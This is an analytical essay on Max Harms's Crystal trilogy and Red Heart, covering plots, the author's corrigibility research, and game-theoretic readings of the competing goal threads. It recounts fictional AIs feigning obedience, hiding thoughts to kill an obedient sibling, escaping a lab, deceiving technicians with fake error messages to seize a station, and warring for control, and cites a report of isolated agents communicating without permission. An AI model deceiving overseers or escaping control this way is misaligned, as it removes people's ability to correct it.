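# Novels Told from Inside an Artificial Mind: The Crystal Trilogy and Red Heart

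## The four novels and their author

The Crystal trilogy and *Red Heart* are science-fiction novels by Max Harms, an AI safety researcher who lives in the western United States. The trilogy's books, *Crystal Society*, *Crystal Mentality* and *Crystal Eternity*, came out in 2016 and 2017. Face, an artificial mind that shares one robot body with several others, narrates most of the trilogy in the first person. Above all, she wants humans to know and adore her. *Red Heart* (2025) is a spy thriller about Yunna, an AI that a secret Chinese government project has built to accept correction. It follows a human spy, Chen Bai.

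Face and Yunna are both artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs that can do most kinds of intellectual work rather than one narrow task. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. A misaligned AI need not be malicious. Face finds people fascinating and craves their company, but she ends the first book planning to rule Mars, which the scientists who built her robot in Rome did not intend.

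### Harms and how he came to write the books

Harms has worked since 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of machines smarter than people. His main subject is corrigibility, roughly an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, which he thinks should be the central design goal for advanced systems (MIRI staff page, *Max Harms*). In the author's note to *Sociedad*, the Spanish edition of *Crystal Society*, Harms (2021) says that he is a software engineer, has helped run a training programme in critical thinking, has given talks on cryonics, and studies the invented language Lojban. He also places himself in the "rationality community", a loose movement around the website LessWrong whose members try to reason better and worry a lot about AI.

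In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Harms said that his views are close to those of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that humans, as the cleverest animals on the planet, have reshaped it to suit themselves and driven other species to extinction, and that a machine much cleverer than humans might do the same to them. Engineers learned to build aeroplanes by crashing some and improving the design, but a mistake that kills everyone leaves nobody to try again. He also pointed out, much as Face might, that no being has ever had a personal connection with all of humanity, since even the most famous person cannot hold private conversations with a billion people, but that an AI may soon be able to.

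The rationality community has its own kind of novel, which fans call rationalist fiction. Its basic rule is that the plot must follow realistically from the starting conditions the author sets. No coincidence rescues the hero, and nobody turns stupid because the story needs it. The front matter of the Crystal books carries a notice in Spanish, "Sin milagros" ("no miracles"). In *Review of 'Crystal Society'*, shurain thought the novel owed a lot to LessWrong. Readers who know the genre's rule also hold Harms to it. On Goodreads' *Crystal Society* page, one reviewer who loved the first half still complained that the AI reaches the outside world by a method so visible that its keepers must be acting like idiots for the sake of the plot.

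Harms put little effort into launching the trilogy. Writing on LessWrong as Raelifin, he recalled that he "just slammed them out there" and gave the first book away. *Crystal Society* has a 2016 copyright, and readers were reviewing it by 28 January of that year, so the January 2017 publication date on Goodreads probably belongs to a later edition. Its licence lets anyone copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes, and puts it in the public domain on 1 January 2039, the year in which the story is set. Goodreads dates *Crystal Mentality* to 17 January 2017. The copyright notice in the Spanish edition, *Mentalidad* (2021), gives 2018 for the original, but that must be wrong or refer to a revision, since reviews begin in February 2017. The notice in *Eternidad* (2021), the Spanish edition of *Crystal Eternity*, gives 2017 for the original. Artifacs Libros distributes all three Spanish versions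 free. The second and third are Google machine translations tidied by an editor, so their wording differs somewhat from Harms's own.

Harms tried harder with *Red Heart*, which he thought might have broader appeal. He wanted to get over his "allergy to marketing", so early in 2025 he wrote to a number of literary agents. Very few showed interest, and most gave no reason. One said that a white man writing about China would struggle to find a publisher and would probably need a Chinese co-author, and that with luck the book might reach shops in 2027. Harms found that far too slow, perhaps partly because he expects humans to lose control of AI somewhere in the early 2030s, with wide error bars. He published the book himself on 3 November 2025, the date on NetGalley's *Red Heart* page.

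He does research at MIRI, then goes home and writes stories inspired by it. He advises other writers to treat fiction as a sideline, ideally alongside useful technical work, and to show their drafts to blunt readers. He thinks a language model is good enough for a first step if the prompt stops it from flattering the writer.

### The Crystal trilogy

The summaries that follow give away how the books end.

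The viewpoint character of a story is the one whose perceptions and thoughts the narration follows, whether or not that character says "I". Face is the viewpoint character for most of the trilogy and does say "I", but Harms writes some scenes from other viewpoints. The first book has a scene from the viewpoint of Avram Malka, a sullen mercenary, and another from that of an alien. The second opens with Nathan Daniels, a deserter from the US army who follows the robot and doesn't trust it. By the third, chapters are named after their viewpoint characters. The pronoun "she" for Face comes from the blurb, though Face denies having any gender.

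*Crystal Society* begins in a university laboratory in Rome, in a world of mass automation and mass unemployment. An alien ship has recently reached Earth after a fourteen-year flight, but its computers share no technology or wisdom and only broadcast messages calling humans perverts. Face wakes up inside the robot Socrates, a moment she remembers perfectly, and finds several siblings already there. Dream wants to be clever, Vista wants to perceive everything, and Wiki, Growth and Safety have their own purposes. The siblings share the body and its memories, and use a kind of internal currency to trade for control of the body. Scientists have killed earlier siblings, and some scientists now talk of destroying the rest. Within seconds Face works out that she exists because the others need somebody to win the humans over, and none of them cares enough about humans to do it well.

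The siblings pose as a single person, Crystal Socrates, and look for holes in the laboratory's security. They get online, earn money and hire people to act for them. Crystal later tells Malka that the helpers included a lawyer in Moscow, a mercenary and some actors, and that their job was to get the robot out of Rome. The humans who get it out belong to Las Águilas Rojas, the Red Eagles, revolutionaries who want to escape Earth's high-tech society and have a colony on Mars. Their captain, Zephyr, another army deserter, becomes the robot's lover and most loyal ally.

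The book ends on a private space station in orbit, where an attempt to settle matters with the aliens goes badly. The aliens, whom humans call the nameless, have no notion of lying. The siblings exploit this by threatening to blow up the aliens' ship with invisible bomb magic unless it carries the robot and its friends to Mars. There had been a real bomb aboard, ten kilograms of explosive on a timer, but it didn't go off when the timer reached zero. Wiki examines the device at length and finds no defect, and the siblings don't tell Zephyr about the unexplained failure.

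In *Crystal Mentality* the humans learn that the real nameless are plants, and that the large animals that met people on the station are only their servants. The alien ship is later wrecked on Mars, and the siblings build a base from its hull, where they have access to far more of the crystal computers that house them. By now Vista and Dream have merged into a single mind, Vision. With more at stake, the siblings' old bargain breaks down, and they start trying to shut one another off permanently.

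The last chapters cut between two views of one battle. Face narrates the fight with Vision and Growth for command of a swarm of robots, promising each of them an alliance against the other. The third-person passages follow Zephyr as she runs through the swarm towards the bunker that holds the crystal. Face has built her a pair of robotic legs and hidden in them a false story about an alien program that has taken control of Crystal. Zephyr believes the story and, with her suit torn and her air running low, rips out the cables before losing consciousness.

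Face, Vision and Growth argue inside a disconnected crystal over which of them has won. A copy of Vision has just left by rocket, and a copy of Growth, code name Acorn, is already on Earth and probably runs the planet in secret. Zephyr wakes and finds a patch on her suit that she cannot remember applying. She straps the crystal to her pack and drives off into the Martian night, telling it that love wins in the end.

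*Crystal Eternity* opens after Zephyr has delivered the crystal to an Indian research station. The technicians there restart it using a procedure Face designed, which wakes her and leaves her siblings dormant. She can communicate only through a text connection. She types out error messages from an operating system that doesn't exist, confesses part of the truth about herself as a distraction, and lets the technicians discover a program that looks helpful. When they run it, she takes control of the station. The war then becomes a contest between minds with nearly godlike power. Face builds herself up on Mars and copies the colonists' minds, including Zephyr's, into her own. She and Zephyr become so entangled that the "I" of the later Face chapters refers to both of them. Acorn spreads over Earth like a tumour, while Vision holds a fortress in Tokyo called the Nexus.

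The plot now depends on a law of nature that the characters call Ro, which prevents the extinction of humanity and of the nameless. Any one person can die, but something will save the last few. Vision demonstrates this to Xandra, a nine-year-old girl, with a pistol and a coin. If the coin lands acorn side up, Vision will kill every human in her power. Vision tries her best to make it land that way, but it doesn't. She then offers to give up the Nexus if a second toss shows Xandra's face, which is on neither side of the coin. It lands on its edge, where a distorted patch of the pattern looks a little like a face. Vision keeps her word and hands the fortress to Athena, a new AI that a man named Myrodyn designed to protect people. Athena flies it off the planet with the humans inside.

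Vision then drops the pieces of the shattered moon on Earth to stop Acorn. The heat ends life there, but Acorn's warships escape. Face trades her body on Mars for Vision's alien mothership, which still has nameless aboard, and sends out a message that makes the whole fleet chase her. Vision overhears the message and finds that she cannot hold the thought in her mind. After a three-week chase, Face dives into the sun and kills the last known nameless in the system, which should have been impossible under Ro. The sun erupts, burns up the fleet and scorches Mars.

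Zephyr and other copied colonists have already escaped to the asteroid belt in craft the size of cars. Vision is running many copies of Face deep under Mars, hoping to find out how the trick worked, and one of these copies narrates the final chapter. It studies a recording in which Zephyr comes to Athena's ship and takes Xandra away. By its count, Zephyr and Xandra are out there with eighty-five other humans and a dog.

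In the epilogue, Face declares herself a god and speaks to the humans still in Athena's care, who live in what Face calls a prison and a fiction. She addressed the same people in the prologue to the first book, telling them that their world was a lie and that she had sent agents to whisper this story to them. The whole trilogy is therefore framed as a speech by Face to these humans, whom she wants back.

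Several events seem to conflict with "no miracles". A bomb fails without a defect, a coin stands on its edge, and a star explodes on cue. Harms seems to have written one peculiar law into the starting conditions and let the plot follow it, and the bomb in the first book reads like an early sign that he had this in mind. The solution is clever, though a law under which the last survivors cannot die serves much the same purpose as luck in other thrillers.

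### Red Heart

Years after leaving China, Chen Bai returns on a mission for the CIA, posing as an expert in AI alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers want. He gets a job at a secret government laboratory in the mountains of Guizhou and starts passing its research to the Americans. At the laboratory he meets Yunna, the world's first AGI. According to NetGalley's synopsis, he expects a terrible weapon but finds something that seems to promise a harmonious future. As he grows closer to her, he begins to worry that the Chinese and American governments both see her only as a tool. He has to choose between the country that raised him, the Westerners who offer him revenge, and Yunna.

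Harms starts the story in October 2023, in an alternate timeline where AI has moved faster. He knew the date was unrealistically early and wanted to signal that without distracting readers. He pictured Yunna as a model about the size of a "GPT-6.5" in OpenAI's numbering. Bayesian Investor's review, *Red Heart* (2025), describes the setting as borderline historical fiction, with public AI systems much like the real ones and a secret project that has pulled ahead through unusual diligence about small efficiencies. The reviewer found it hard to follow how fast Yunna was progressing, because her trainers almost never show surprise at her new abilities.

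For the first half of *Red Heart*, Bai watches every word. *A review of Red Heart, the new alignment novel by Max Harms*, written by a friend of Harms who works in AI safety, describes brand-new buildings, an obedient office and a man with no contact with friends or family, whose official job would make anyone paranoid even without the spying. At the midpoint caution is no longer enough and he has to take risks, while a boss, a new friend and a love interest turn from chess pieces into people. In the discussion under *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, one commenter objected that the book's depiction of China was not accurate. Harms answered that several Chinese readers had gone through the book before publication and seemed to find it broadly authentic, and he asked what they had missed. The reply gave the boss as an example, saying that a heart-to-heart about moral philosophy with a Communist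 Party superior was "actually insane".

Reviewers only hint at the ending, and their hints differ. Harms's friend reports that it is neither utopia nor the death of everyone. Bayesian Investor describes a "nice ending" that requires a lot of luck. Lunt, in *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, calls the book "a Chinese AI doomsday scenario", and in the discussion compares its AI to a difficult enemy that the main character could in theory beat. The book may end with the danger unresolved, which would reconcile these accounts. Another commenter on Lunt's review supports this reading. He found it realistic that Yunna's developers would believe at the end that they had probably made her corrigible, guessed their confidence at about 80%, and added that it is no guide to how confident the reader should be.

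## A mind made of competing goals

The scientists in Rome wanted to build one mind. In the first chapter of the trilogy, an elderly researcher named Sadiq Naresh explains their theory to the robot. He says that no single part of the human brain holds consciousness, and that people feel whole because the parts have so many connections. If a surgeon separated the two hemispheres, he says, each would act on its own and presumably form its own identity. Naresh expected several goal-driven programs to fuse once they had to share a body, but they didn't. One Goodreads reader recommends the book to anyone fascinated by patients who have had a callosotomy, the operation that cuts the link between the hemispheres.

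Naresh's team calls the programs goal threads, but the programs call each other siblings. Together they make up the society. Each has a Purpose, the single thing it wants for its own sake. Face thinks "obsessed" is much too weak a word. A person is obsessed when one interest crowds out their other interests, and the siblings have no other interests.

### The siblings and their Purposes

Face wants to be known and adored by humans, and to know them in return. Wiki wants to know everything, and is no more interested in the present than in any other moment. Vista wants to perceive the whole universe in perfect detail and from every point of view. When a farmer looks at a plant and sees a weed, and a hunter sees that an animal has just bitten a leaf, Vista wants to see both. Dream wants to be clever but doesn't much care whether anyone uses his ideas. Asked to add two and two, he would avoid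 saying "four" if he could. Growth wants to get stronger in every respect, including skills, reputation and physical resources. Safety wants the society to survive. A seventh sibling, Heart, joins them later.

All the siblings want to survive, since Wiki can't learn and Face can't be adored if they no longer exist. Safety wants survival for its own sake, but for the others it is an instrumental goal, wanted only because it helps them achieve something else. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Harms used the same distinction against the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who doubts that AIs will try to preserve themselves, given that they did not evolve. Harms thinks this confuses two kinds of wanting. Humans value staying alive as an end in itself, but a machine trying to do almost anything has a reason to keep running until it has done it.

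All the siblings already want to live, but Face explains that Safety is still useful because the others have to divide their attention. A sibling can split itself into smaller "aspects" that work on different tasks, but each aspect is less intelligent than the whole. In an emergency, it is better to have one sibling who thinks about survival all the time than five who each give it a fraction of their minds.

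The siblings made Face for a similar reason. Vista had promised to listen to Naresh while the others were busy, but got distracted by the fit of his trousers, and Naresh lost his temper. Growth, who had noticed that pacing and muttering came before an earlier killing, made the robot ask whether Naresh was going to kill one of them. This alarmed Mira Gallo, the head of ethics, and she decided to disconnect the whole system. The siblings tried to work out what might change her mind, but when one asked how far humans believe claims of altruism, nobody knew. Growth repeated his proposal for a new sibling devoted to understanding people, and this time most of the others agreed.

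The scientists had built one sibling, Sacrifice, to care what humans wanted and obey them. She fought every action that no human had asked for, using all her power and then any more she received. The other siblings discovered that they could kill her, and did. The robot then started refusing orders, so the scientists wiped all the siblings and rebuilt them, including Sacrifice. The new siblings invented private thought, which let them kill Sacrifice without her seeing it coming. They pretended to be obedient, but they also created a cautious sibling named Safety. Somebody noticed that the robot was avoiding dangerous situations, and the scientists wiped the siblings again. The third set killed Sacrifice as soon as they could.

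By then the scientists seem to have added a guard. Face is horrified to notice a huge, silent presence at the edge of the shared memory, which the siblings call the Advocate. Wiki tells Face that the Advocate is very powerful and rather stupid, and that she seems to care only about the living. She fought for Sacrifice during the murder but lost interest the moment Sacrifice was dead. Otherwise she speaks up only when the siblings have put another sibling to sleep against its will. She presses them to wake the sleeper, which stops a majority from silencing a sibling forever.

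### What strength buys

The siblings use strength as a currency, which they spend to move an arm or say a sentence. Overruling other siblings' objections takes much more strength, which gradually passes to those who had to give way, so a sibling who loses one argument can win a later one. When one sibling does something that serves another's Purpose, the second automatically gives the first some strength as a kind of gratitude. Siblings can also transfer strength deliberately, in exchange for information or to repay a loan. According to Face, this system gives everyone a roughly equal share of the body at the moments that matter most to them.

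Within minutes of waking, Face gets her first lesson in how the mind's goals compete. The others have given her enough strength to take over the body, but she can't yet tell an eye from a mouth. Vista picks out the human shapes for her, and Face feels her strength draining to Vista. Face searches the shared memory for an explanation and learns that Vista has no affection for her. Vista thinks that Face may help them survive the scientists and, more immediately, wants the strength.

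A sibling with enough strength can dominate the others for a while. Dream writes the speech that persuades Gallo not to disconnect the robot, and the others' gratitude makes him enormously strong. Several siblings then want to ask Naresh where the robot's crystal computer came from. Dream refuses because he sees nothing clever in asking a question just to get the answer. Wiki asks whether someone as inventive as Dream couldn't work out how the answer might lead to a hundred new ideas. Dream admits that he has lost the argument, and he hates it. He proposes to put everyone else to sleep for six minutes and keep the answer to himself. When they protest, he puts only Wiki to sleep, for an hour, and threatens to punish anyone who sells Wiki the answer. The others decide that even leaving notes in the shared memory isn't worth the risk.

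Meanwhile, Naresh stands in front of the robot, waiting for a reply. Face uses the last of her strength to give him one. Dream later gives her a little gratitude for warming Naresh up. Face reminds the others that this is her purpose, but they ignore her.

That evening, Gallo tells a room full of colleagues that the robot would kill a child to learn something if its value system favored doing so. Face wants to deny it at once, but she has too little influence left to act alone. Wiki won't help her because Gallo is right, and Safety doesn't want to attract attention. So Face proposes that the robot merely shake its head, which is vague enough for Wiki and quiet enough for Safety. It is a good comic scene, and it shows how easy a compromise can be when each party wants only one thing.

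An example with invented numbers, not taken from the novel, shows why such minds trade. Suppose Face wants to take the body into a crowd to meet strangers, and the outing is worth 10 units of strength to her. Safety dislikes crowds and would need 4 units to make up for the outing. If Face gives him 7, each ends up 3 units better off than if the body had stayed in. Any amount between 4 and 10 leaves both better off. If Safety needed 12, no amount would satisfy them both, and the body would stay where it was. The siblings can agree on an amount without agreeing on whether popularity matters more than survival.

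The goals haggle over prices in the book, too. When Face has to answer Gallo properly, Dream offers her some ideas and hints at a fee. She refuses to pay in advance but says that good ideas will earn gratitude. She has already thought of his first suggestion.

Growth, who has read a lot of economics, supplies part of the answer that the robot finally gives. It cites David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist who showed that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the gains depend on what each gives up to produce something. A robot that writes better stories than any human may still do best to concentrate on mathematics and get its stories from humans. Face is impressed and applies the idea to the robot's own mind. Vista sees better than Wiki and Wiki theorises better than Vista, so by trading they may both do better than if one of them had twice the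 mind and the other did not exist.

The robot also assures the scientists that goodwill always beats hostility in the long run. Ricardo did not prove this, because he compared trading with a partner only to leaving the partner alone, not to taking everything the partner has.

### When fighting pays

Let *s* be a sibling's share of control in peacetime, *p* its chance of winning a fight for sole control, and *c* the cost of fighting, with *s* and *c* measured as fractions of what sole control is worth. The winner takes everything and a loser gets nothing, so on average a fight brings in *p* − *c*. Fighting beats peace when

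*p* > *s* + *c*.

Suppconflict again involves invented values, with six equal siblings who each have a share of about 0.17. In the laboratory, sole control is worth 10, because it brings only one closely watched robot. The loss from a fight is 5, because the scientists may notice and wipe them all. That makes *c* equal to 0.5, so a sibling needs a better than 67% chance of winning. On Mars, sole control is worth 100, because it brings a base and much more crystal to think with. If the loss from a fight is still 5, *c* falls to 0.05, and a 22% chance is enough. A sibling with a 25% chance would therefore keep the peace in the laboratory but attack on Mars, even if it had become no more hostile.

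This is the most natural explanation of the turn in *Crystal Mentality*. The siblings no longer fear a scientist's off switch, and they have more to win. The Advocate's habits may also help explain why they try to kill their rivals when they could put them to sleep. She works to wake sleepers but ignores the dead, so an attacker who wants lasting control has to kill.

This account doesn't explain why the siblings fight instead of settling. Fighting wastes resources, so they should be able to find a settlement that all of them prefer. The political scientist James Fearon raised this puzzle about human wars in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). One of his answers was that the parties may be unable to commit to a settlement, which fits the siblings well.

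Suppose only Face and Growth are left, each with half the control, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Growth acquires more crystal, and his chance of winning rises to 70%. He can now expect 0.6 from a fight, more than the 0.5 he has now, while Face can expect only 0.2. Any settlement that gives Growth between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than a fight. But Growth will use his larger share to get even stronger. Next week his chance of winning may be 95%, and then he can demand everything, whatever he promised today. If Face sees that coming, she does better to attack now, while a fight is still worth 0.2 to her. Growth can work this out too, which gives him a reason to strike first.

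In Rome, the scientists and the Advocate served as crude enforcers among the siblings. The scientists would have killed all sides in an open war, and the Advocate guarded any sibling who fell asleep. On Mars, the siblings can rely on promises much less, and in the last battle Face offers Vision an alliance against Growth while offering Growth the same alliance against Vision.

In the early chapters, Face knows that Wiki would kill a child to learn something trivial if he were strong enough and nobody would retaliate. This doesn't trouble her, because she and probably some of the others would stop him, and he will hardly ever be strong enough to overrule them. The child's safety depends on a balance of power among the siblings, at least one of whom doesn't care about children at all, and it would end if one sibling became strong enough to overrule the rest.

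Readers disagree about how well Harms handles the change. On the Goodreads page for *Crystal Mentality*, Anna appreciated his attempt to show how minds that began by cooperating turned hostile. Timothy was less satisfied, because the first book had let him in on the scheming, as in a heist film, while this one seemed to tell him about things after they had happened. He attributed this to the leaps in technology. Another reader wanted chapters told by the other siblings. That seems fair, since the argument about promises depends on what each sibling expects the others to do, and the reader mostly gets Face's expectations.

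### Why the siblings don't merge

A war between parts of one mind looks especially wasteful when the parts know how to write new minds. They made Face in moments, so they might instead make a single successor who wants some of what each of them wants.

The economist John Harsanyi worked out in 1955 what such a successor would have to be like. Suppose that each member of a group has coherent preferences, including preferences between gambles, so that a number called its utility measures how much it wants each outcome and it always picks the gamble with the highest average utility. Suppose that the group as a whole also chooses in this way. And suppose that whenever every member is indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its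 choices:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

If the group must also prefer any option that helps some member and harms none, every weight is positive. The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be, so the siblings would argue about that.

In the earlier example, the outing is worth 10 to Face and −4 to Safety. A merged mind that weighted them equally would add these to get 6, and go. If it gave Safety three times Face's weight, it would get 10 − 12 = −2 and stay in. In neither case would one goal compensate the other. As separate minds, Face and Safety can settle each dispute as it comes up, and the loser gets something in return. To merge, they would have to agree on one set of weights for every future decision.

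Writers on LessWrong have argued about how stable an unmerged committee can be. John Wentworth's "Why Subagents?" (2019) points out that a committee whose members all hold vetoes can avoid being exploited without behaving as if it had one overall utility. "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, makes the case against such committees. Their members can gain by agreeing in advance to accept losses on some decisions in exchange for wins on others, and the more such agreements they make, the more the committee behaves like a single agent. Suppose that, besides Face's outing, the committee is considering a day in hiding, which is worth 10 to Safety and minus 4 to Face. If each can veto the other's plan, neither happens, but if they agree beforehand to do both, each comes out 6 ahead.

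Strength already lets the siblings make deals like this across time, so the society in the first book is part of the way to being one mind. Face partly notices this when she relives the others' memory of the crisis in which they created her. She can't always tell which sibling had which thought, and she wonders if Naresh was closer to his "integration" than he realised.

The kind of goals they have probably keeps them from merging. When the robot explains to Naresh why removing a module counts as death, it says that the old Vista had a goal directed at herself, so any break in her continuity would mean failure. Most of the siblings have goals like this. Wiki wants to be the one who knows, and would get nothing from a world in which somebody else knew everything. Face wants to be adored, which requires her to exist and to know that she is adored. Such a mind can accept a merger only if it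 regards the merged mind as itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Harms also says that preserving one's current values is useful for almost any goal, and a merger dilutes those values by design.

Trust is also a problem, because the siblings invented private thought in order to commit a murder. Each of them would have to believe that the others weren't secretly adding something to the new mind.

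Merging is easy when minds have the same Purpose and so nothing to bargain over. Face splits off aspects of herself to handle tasks, and because they share her Purpose, they melt back into her when they have nothing to do. Vista and Dream have different Purposes, but they also merge, becoming Vision by the second book. Merging would appeal to two siblings who expect a war, because they could no longer betray each other. It also shows that siblings with different Purposes can merge, which leaves the reader to wonder why the rest didn't try harder to do so before the fighting started. A reviewer called Karl may have found the practical reason when he compares the shared mind to Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, as a place where a writer can bring any characters together and let them talk. The writer would lose these conversations and arguments if all the siblings merged.

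### Small minds inside a big one

The word "society" recalls Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), a well-known account of how a mind could be built from parts. Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a child stacking blocks. In the child's mind, an agent called Builder builds the tower by calling on other agents to begin it, add to it and decide when to stop. The agent that adds a block calls on simpler ones to find a block, pick it up and put it down. The simplest agents are ones nobody would call intelligent, and the mind's intelligence comes from how they fit together.

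Minsky's agents also have conflicts, but unlike Face and her siblings, they are far too simple to bargain over them. One part of the child wants to build the tower and another wants to knock it down. If the conflict goes on too long, it weakens the larger agency responsible for play, and hunger or sleepiness takes over.

Kaj Sotala, who has written at length on LessWrong about the human mind as a collection of subagents, comes closer to Harms. "Building up to an Internal Family Systems model" (2019) starts with an imaginary robot designed to avoid catastrophes. One part of the robot remembers the conditions just before the last disaster and takes control when they start to recur. Sotala uses this example to explain Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy in which patients get to know their protective "parts". The robot's protective part resembles Safety in Harms's trilogy.

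Sotala had very probably read *Crystal Society* by then. A Goodreads review of 28 January 2016 shows no name, but a later reviewer who also preferred the first half credits a similar opinion to "the review by Kaj". The 2016 reviewer describes the siblings as "essentially sociopathic subagents" who are still surprisingly sympathetic and cooperate for game-theoretic and economic reasons. The reviewer also thought the siblings' strength resembled some theories of mental fatigue. A Bulgarian reader compared the siblings to the voices in a person's head, where one tells you to go on a diet and another wants you to eat that wafer now.

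This account of intelligence has an obvious weakness. A Goodreads reader called Ajam gave up about a sixth of the way through *Crystal Society*, complaining that Harms tries to explain a thinking AI by putting smaller thinking AIs inside it, which avoids the original problem. Philosophers raise the same objection to explaining human thought with a homunculus, a little person inside the head, because someone would then have to explain how the homunculus thinks, and so on without end.

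Harms gives the objection to Face. To convince Gallo that the robot has become one mind, Dream has it describe its thoughts as a pack of dogs running through a mansion. The robot says that several handlers used to shout different orders, but now one head handler keeps all the goals in balance. Face sees at once that this explains nothing, because something would still have to make those goals one being inside the head handler. Naresh nods along, and Face guesses that he pictures the handler as unified because he feels unified himself.

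The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard reply to the regress in *Brainstorms* (1978). Homunculi are harmless as long as each is stupider than the whole it helps to explain. Explaining intelligent behaviour by a committee of narrow, ignorant parts is progress, and if each part consists of even stupider ones, you eventually get down to parts that a simple machine could replace. This reply works for Minsky's Builder but not for the siblings, because Wiki can theorise, Dream can write a persuasive speech, and Face understands logic from her first second. Face's aspects are less intelligent than she is, but only because they are smaller versions of the same mind.

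Ajam is right that the society doesn't explain how a machine could think, but it is much better at explaining how a thinking machine could be undecided. In that one respect, the siblings are simpler than the whole. Wiki and Safety are never torn between goals, but the robot hesitates, contradicts itself and settles for shaking its head. Harms takes intelligence for granted and divides motivation into parts instead, which is more useful for a story about conflicting goals.

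### Purposes and training

The siblings are very convenient for a novelist because you can say what each of them wants in a sentence. In the second chapter, the robot can even read out a numbered list of its active goal threads. The list is partly false, but the scientists find nothing odd about the format.

Nobody can get a list like that from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Their developers train very large networks and reinforce the behaviour they like. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Harms described this as hitting the machine with a "reinforcement learning hammer" until it behaves roughly as you expected. He said that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, is making some progress, but that people mostly don't know why a machine gives one output and not another. Even if engineers could install any goal, he added, they wouldn't know which to choose, since philosophers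 have argued for thousands of years about what is good without settling it.

The scientists in the novel write the goals down explicitly, but the results still surprise them. The old Vista became fixated on the lines in a marble pillar and the grain in a piece of wood because of how her Purpose was coded, and the scientists killed her for it. They wrote obedience into Sacrifice, and the other threads murdered her three times. The team could at least find and replace a misbehaving thread, whereas it is much less clear what one would remove from a trained network.

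Some recent work finds something like a society inside a single model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (January 2026), Junsol Kim and colleagues studied models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looked much more like a conversation among people with different personalities and expertise than ordinary chat models' reasoning did. It had more questions and answers, shifts in viewpoint, and disagreements that were then reconciled. When the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, these conversational patterns became more common.

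The voices in a chain of reasoning resemble Face's aspects more than her siblings, so the siblings are not quite a prediction of them. The voices come from one network, which training has rewarded for one result, and they last only as long as the problem does. Unlike the siblings, they don't save up strength for later or plot to delete each other. Disagreement among them is a way of thinking, as it is when a person argues both sides of a question.

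Separate running copies of a model raise a question closer to the one in the novels. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board without permission. Harms remarked in the interview that each instance of a present-day chatbot feels like a new being because it doesn't share memories with the others. The siblings, by contrast, have many goals but share one memory. Harms could imagine a competitor to today's chatbots with a single global memory that could connect what it learned from users all over the world. He said he didn't know what that would do to society.

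## How the narration wins sympathy for Face

Any of the siblings could have narrated this story, and a Goodreads reader who imagined the other versions decided that Vista's "would be unhinged". Harms chose Face, who wants humans to adore her and so has her own reason to be a likeable narrator.

### The first three paragraphs

The novel opens with a short prologue in which Face speaks like a god to the humans in Athena's care. She would like her story to reach them as a hologram but fears it may arrive as a film, a book or, worse, a song or a stone tablet. Max Savenkov, who loved the novel, urged other Goodreads readers not to let the "somewhat cliche prologue" turn them away.

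The first chapter begins in a much quieter voice. Srdjan, who reviewed *Red Heart* on Goodreads, thought the chapter's opening showed why the trilogy's premise is interesting so well that the review reproduces three paragraphs of it. They begin, "I've always found it unintuitive that humans cannot remember their own births". Before saying in this chapter what she is, Face admits that she has trouble imagining something. Hardly anybody thinks that forgetting one's own birth needs explaining, but Face finds it odd, which briefly makes the reader seem peculiar.

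Then she corrects herself, saying that "born" is perhaps the wrong word and "awoke" would be more accurate. People who correct their own wording tend to seem honest, even when they aren't.

Face then explains that human brains can't store raw sensory data, so people rely on perceptions, which they have to learn. Mid-sentence, she switches from "humans" to "your brains". Strictly speaking, "you" means the captives she addressed in the prologue, but readers will feel that she is talking to them too.

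In the second paragraph Face says, a bit condescendingly but not unkindly, that humans come into the world "half-formed" and are "constantly building themselves". She, by contrast, began with "immediate access to all the memories and experiences of my siblings". This is the strangest idea on the page, and Harms makes it easier to accept with the word "siblings". Several programs reading from one store of memories are hard to picture, but the word lets readers think of the youngest child of a large family, who knows all the old stories without having been there. It also suggests affection, though Face cares no more about Vista than Vista does about her.

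The third paragraph mixes modesty with a boast. Face's mind was "cloudy" at first, and in many ways closer to that of "a lesser animal" than to a person's. Even so, she had a crisp grasp of logic and an all-encompassing sense of Purpose, "which even fully grown humans lack". The order helps her, because she describes herself as a muddled newborn before she claims to be better than the reader. The capital letter on "Purpose" is the first clear sign of how little she resembles a human baby.

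### Inside Face's head, and outside everyone else's

In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), the American critic Wayne Booth gave the best-known account of how narration wins sympathy for a flawed character. His main example was Jane Austen's *Emma*. Emma Woodhouse is rich and vain, ruins a friend's chance of a good marriage, and insults a harmless old acquaintance at a picnic, yet most readers like her. Booth argued that Austen manages this largely by showing events through Emma's eyes, so that readers go along with her instead of judging her. He thought authors could quite generally win strong sympathy for characters without strong virtues by giving long, deep views of their minds.

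Face is harder to sympathize with than Emma, who at least means well by her friend. Harms starts building sympathy for her almost at once. Looking through her siblings' memories, Face finds that scientists are studying the robot. Being known is part of her purpose, and she feels her first wave of pleasure. She says it would be a lie to call this happiness, because her kind doesn't know happiness, sadness or anger in the way that humans do, but that if she were human, she would have been grinning from ear to ear and dancing. Although she disclaims the human emotion, she still gives the reader a picture of it, and the dancing is more memorable than the disclaimer. An instant later she remembers that some of these people talk of destroying the robot, and she feels her first wave of pain, so the reader has shared her delight and dread within seconds of her coming into existence.

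The same treatment softens what Face wants. She wants to be popular, loved, held sacred, and feared and adored at once, and she wants every human to think about her as much as she thinks about them. This would frighten people if a politician said it in an interview, but from inside Face's head it sounds more like loneliness. It doesn't work on everyone. Ajam, the Goodreads reader who gave up early, heard only "teenage angst".

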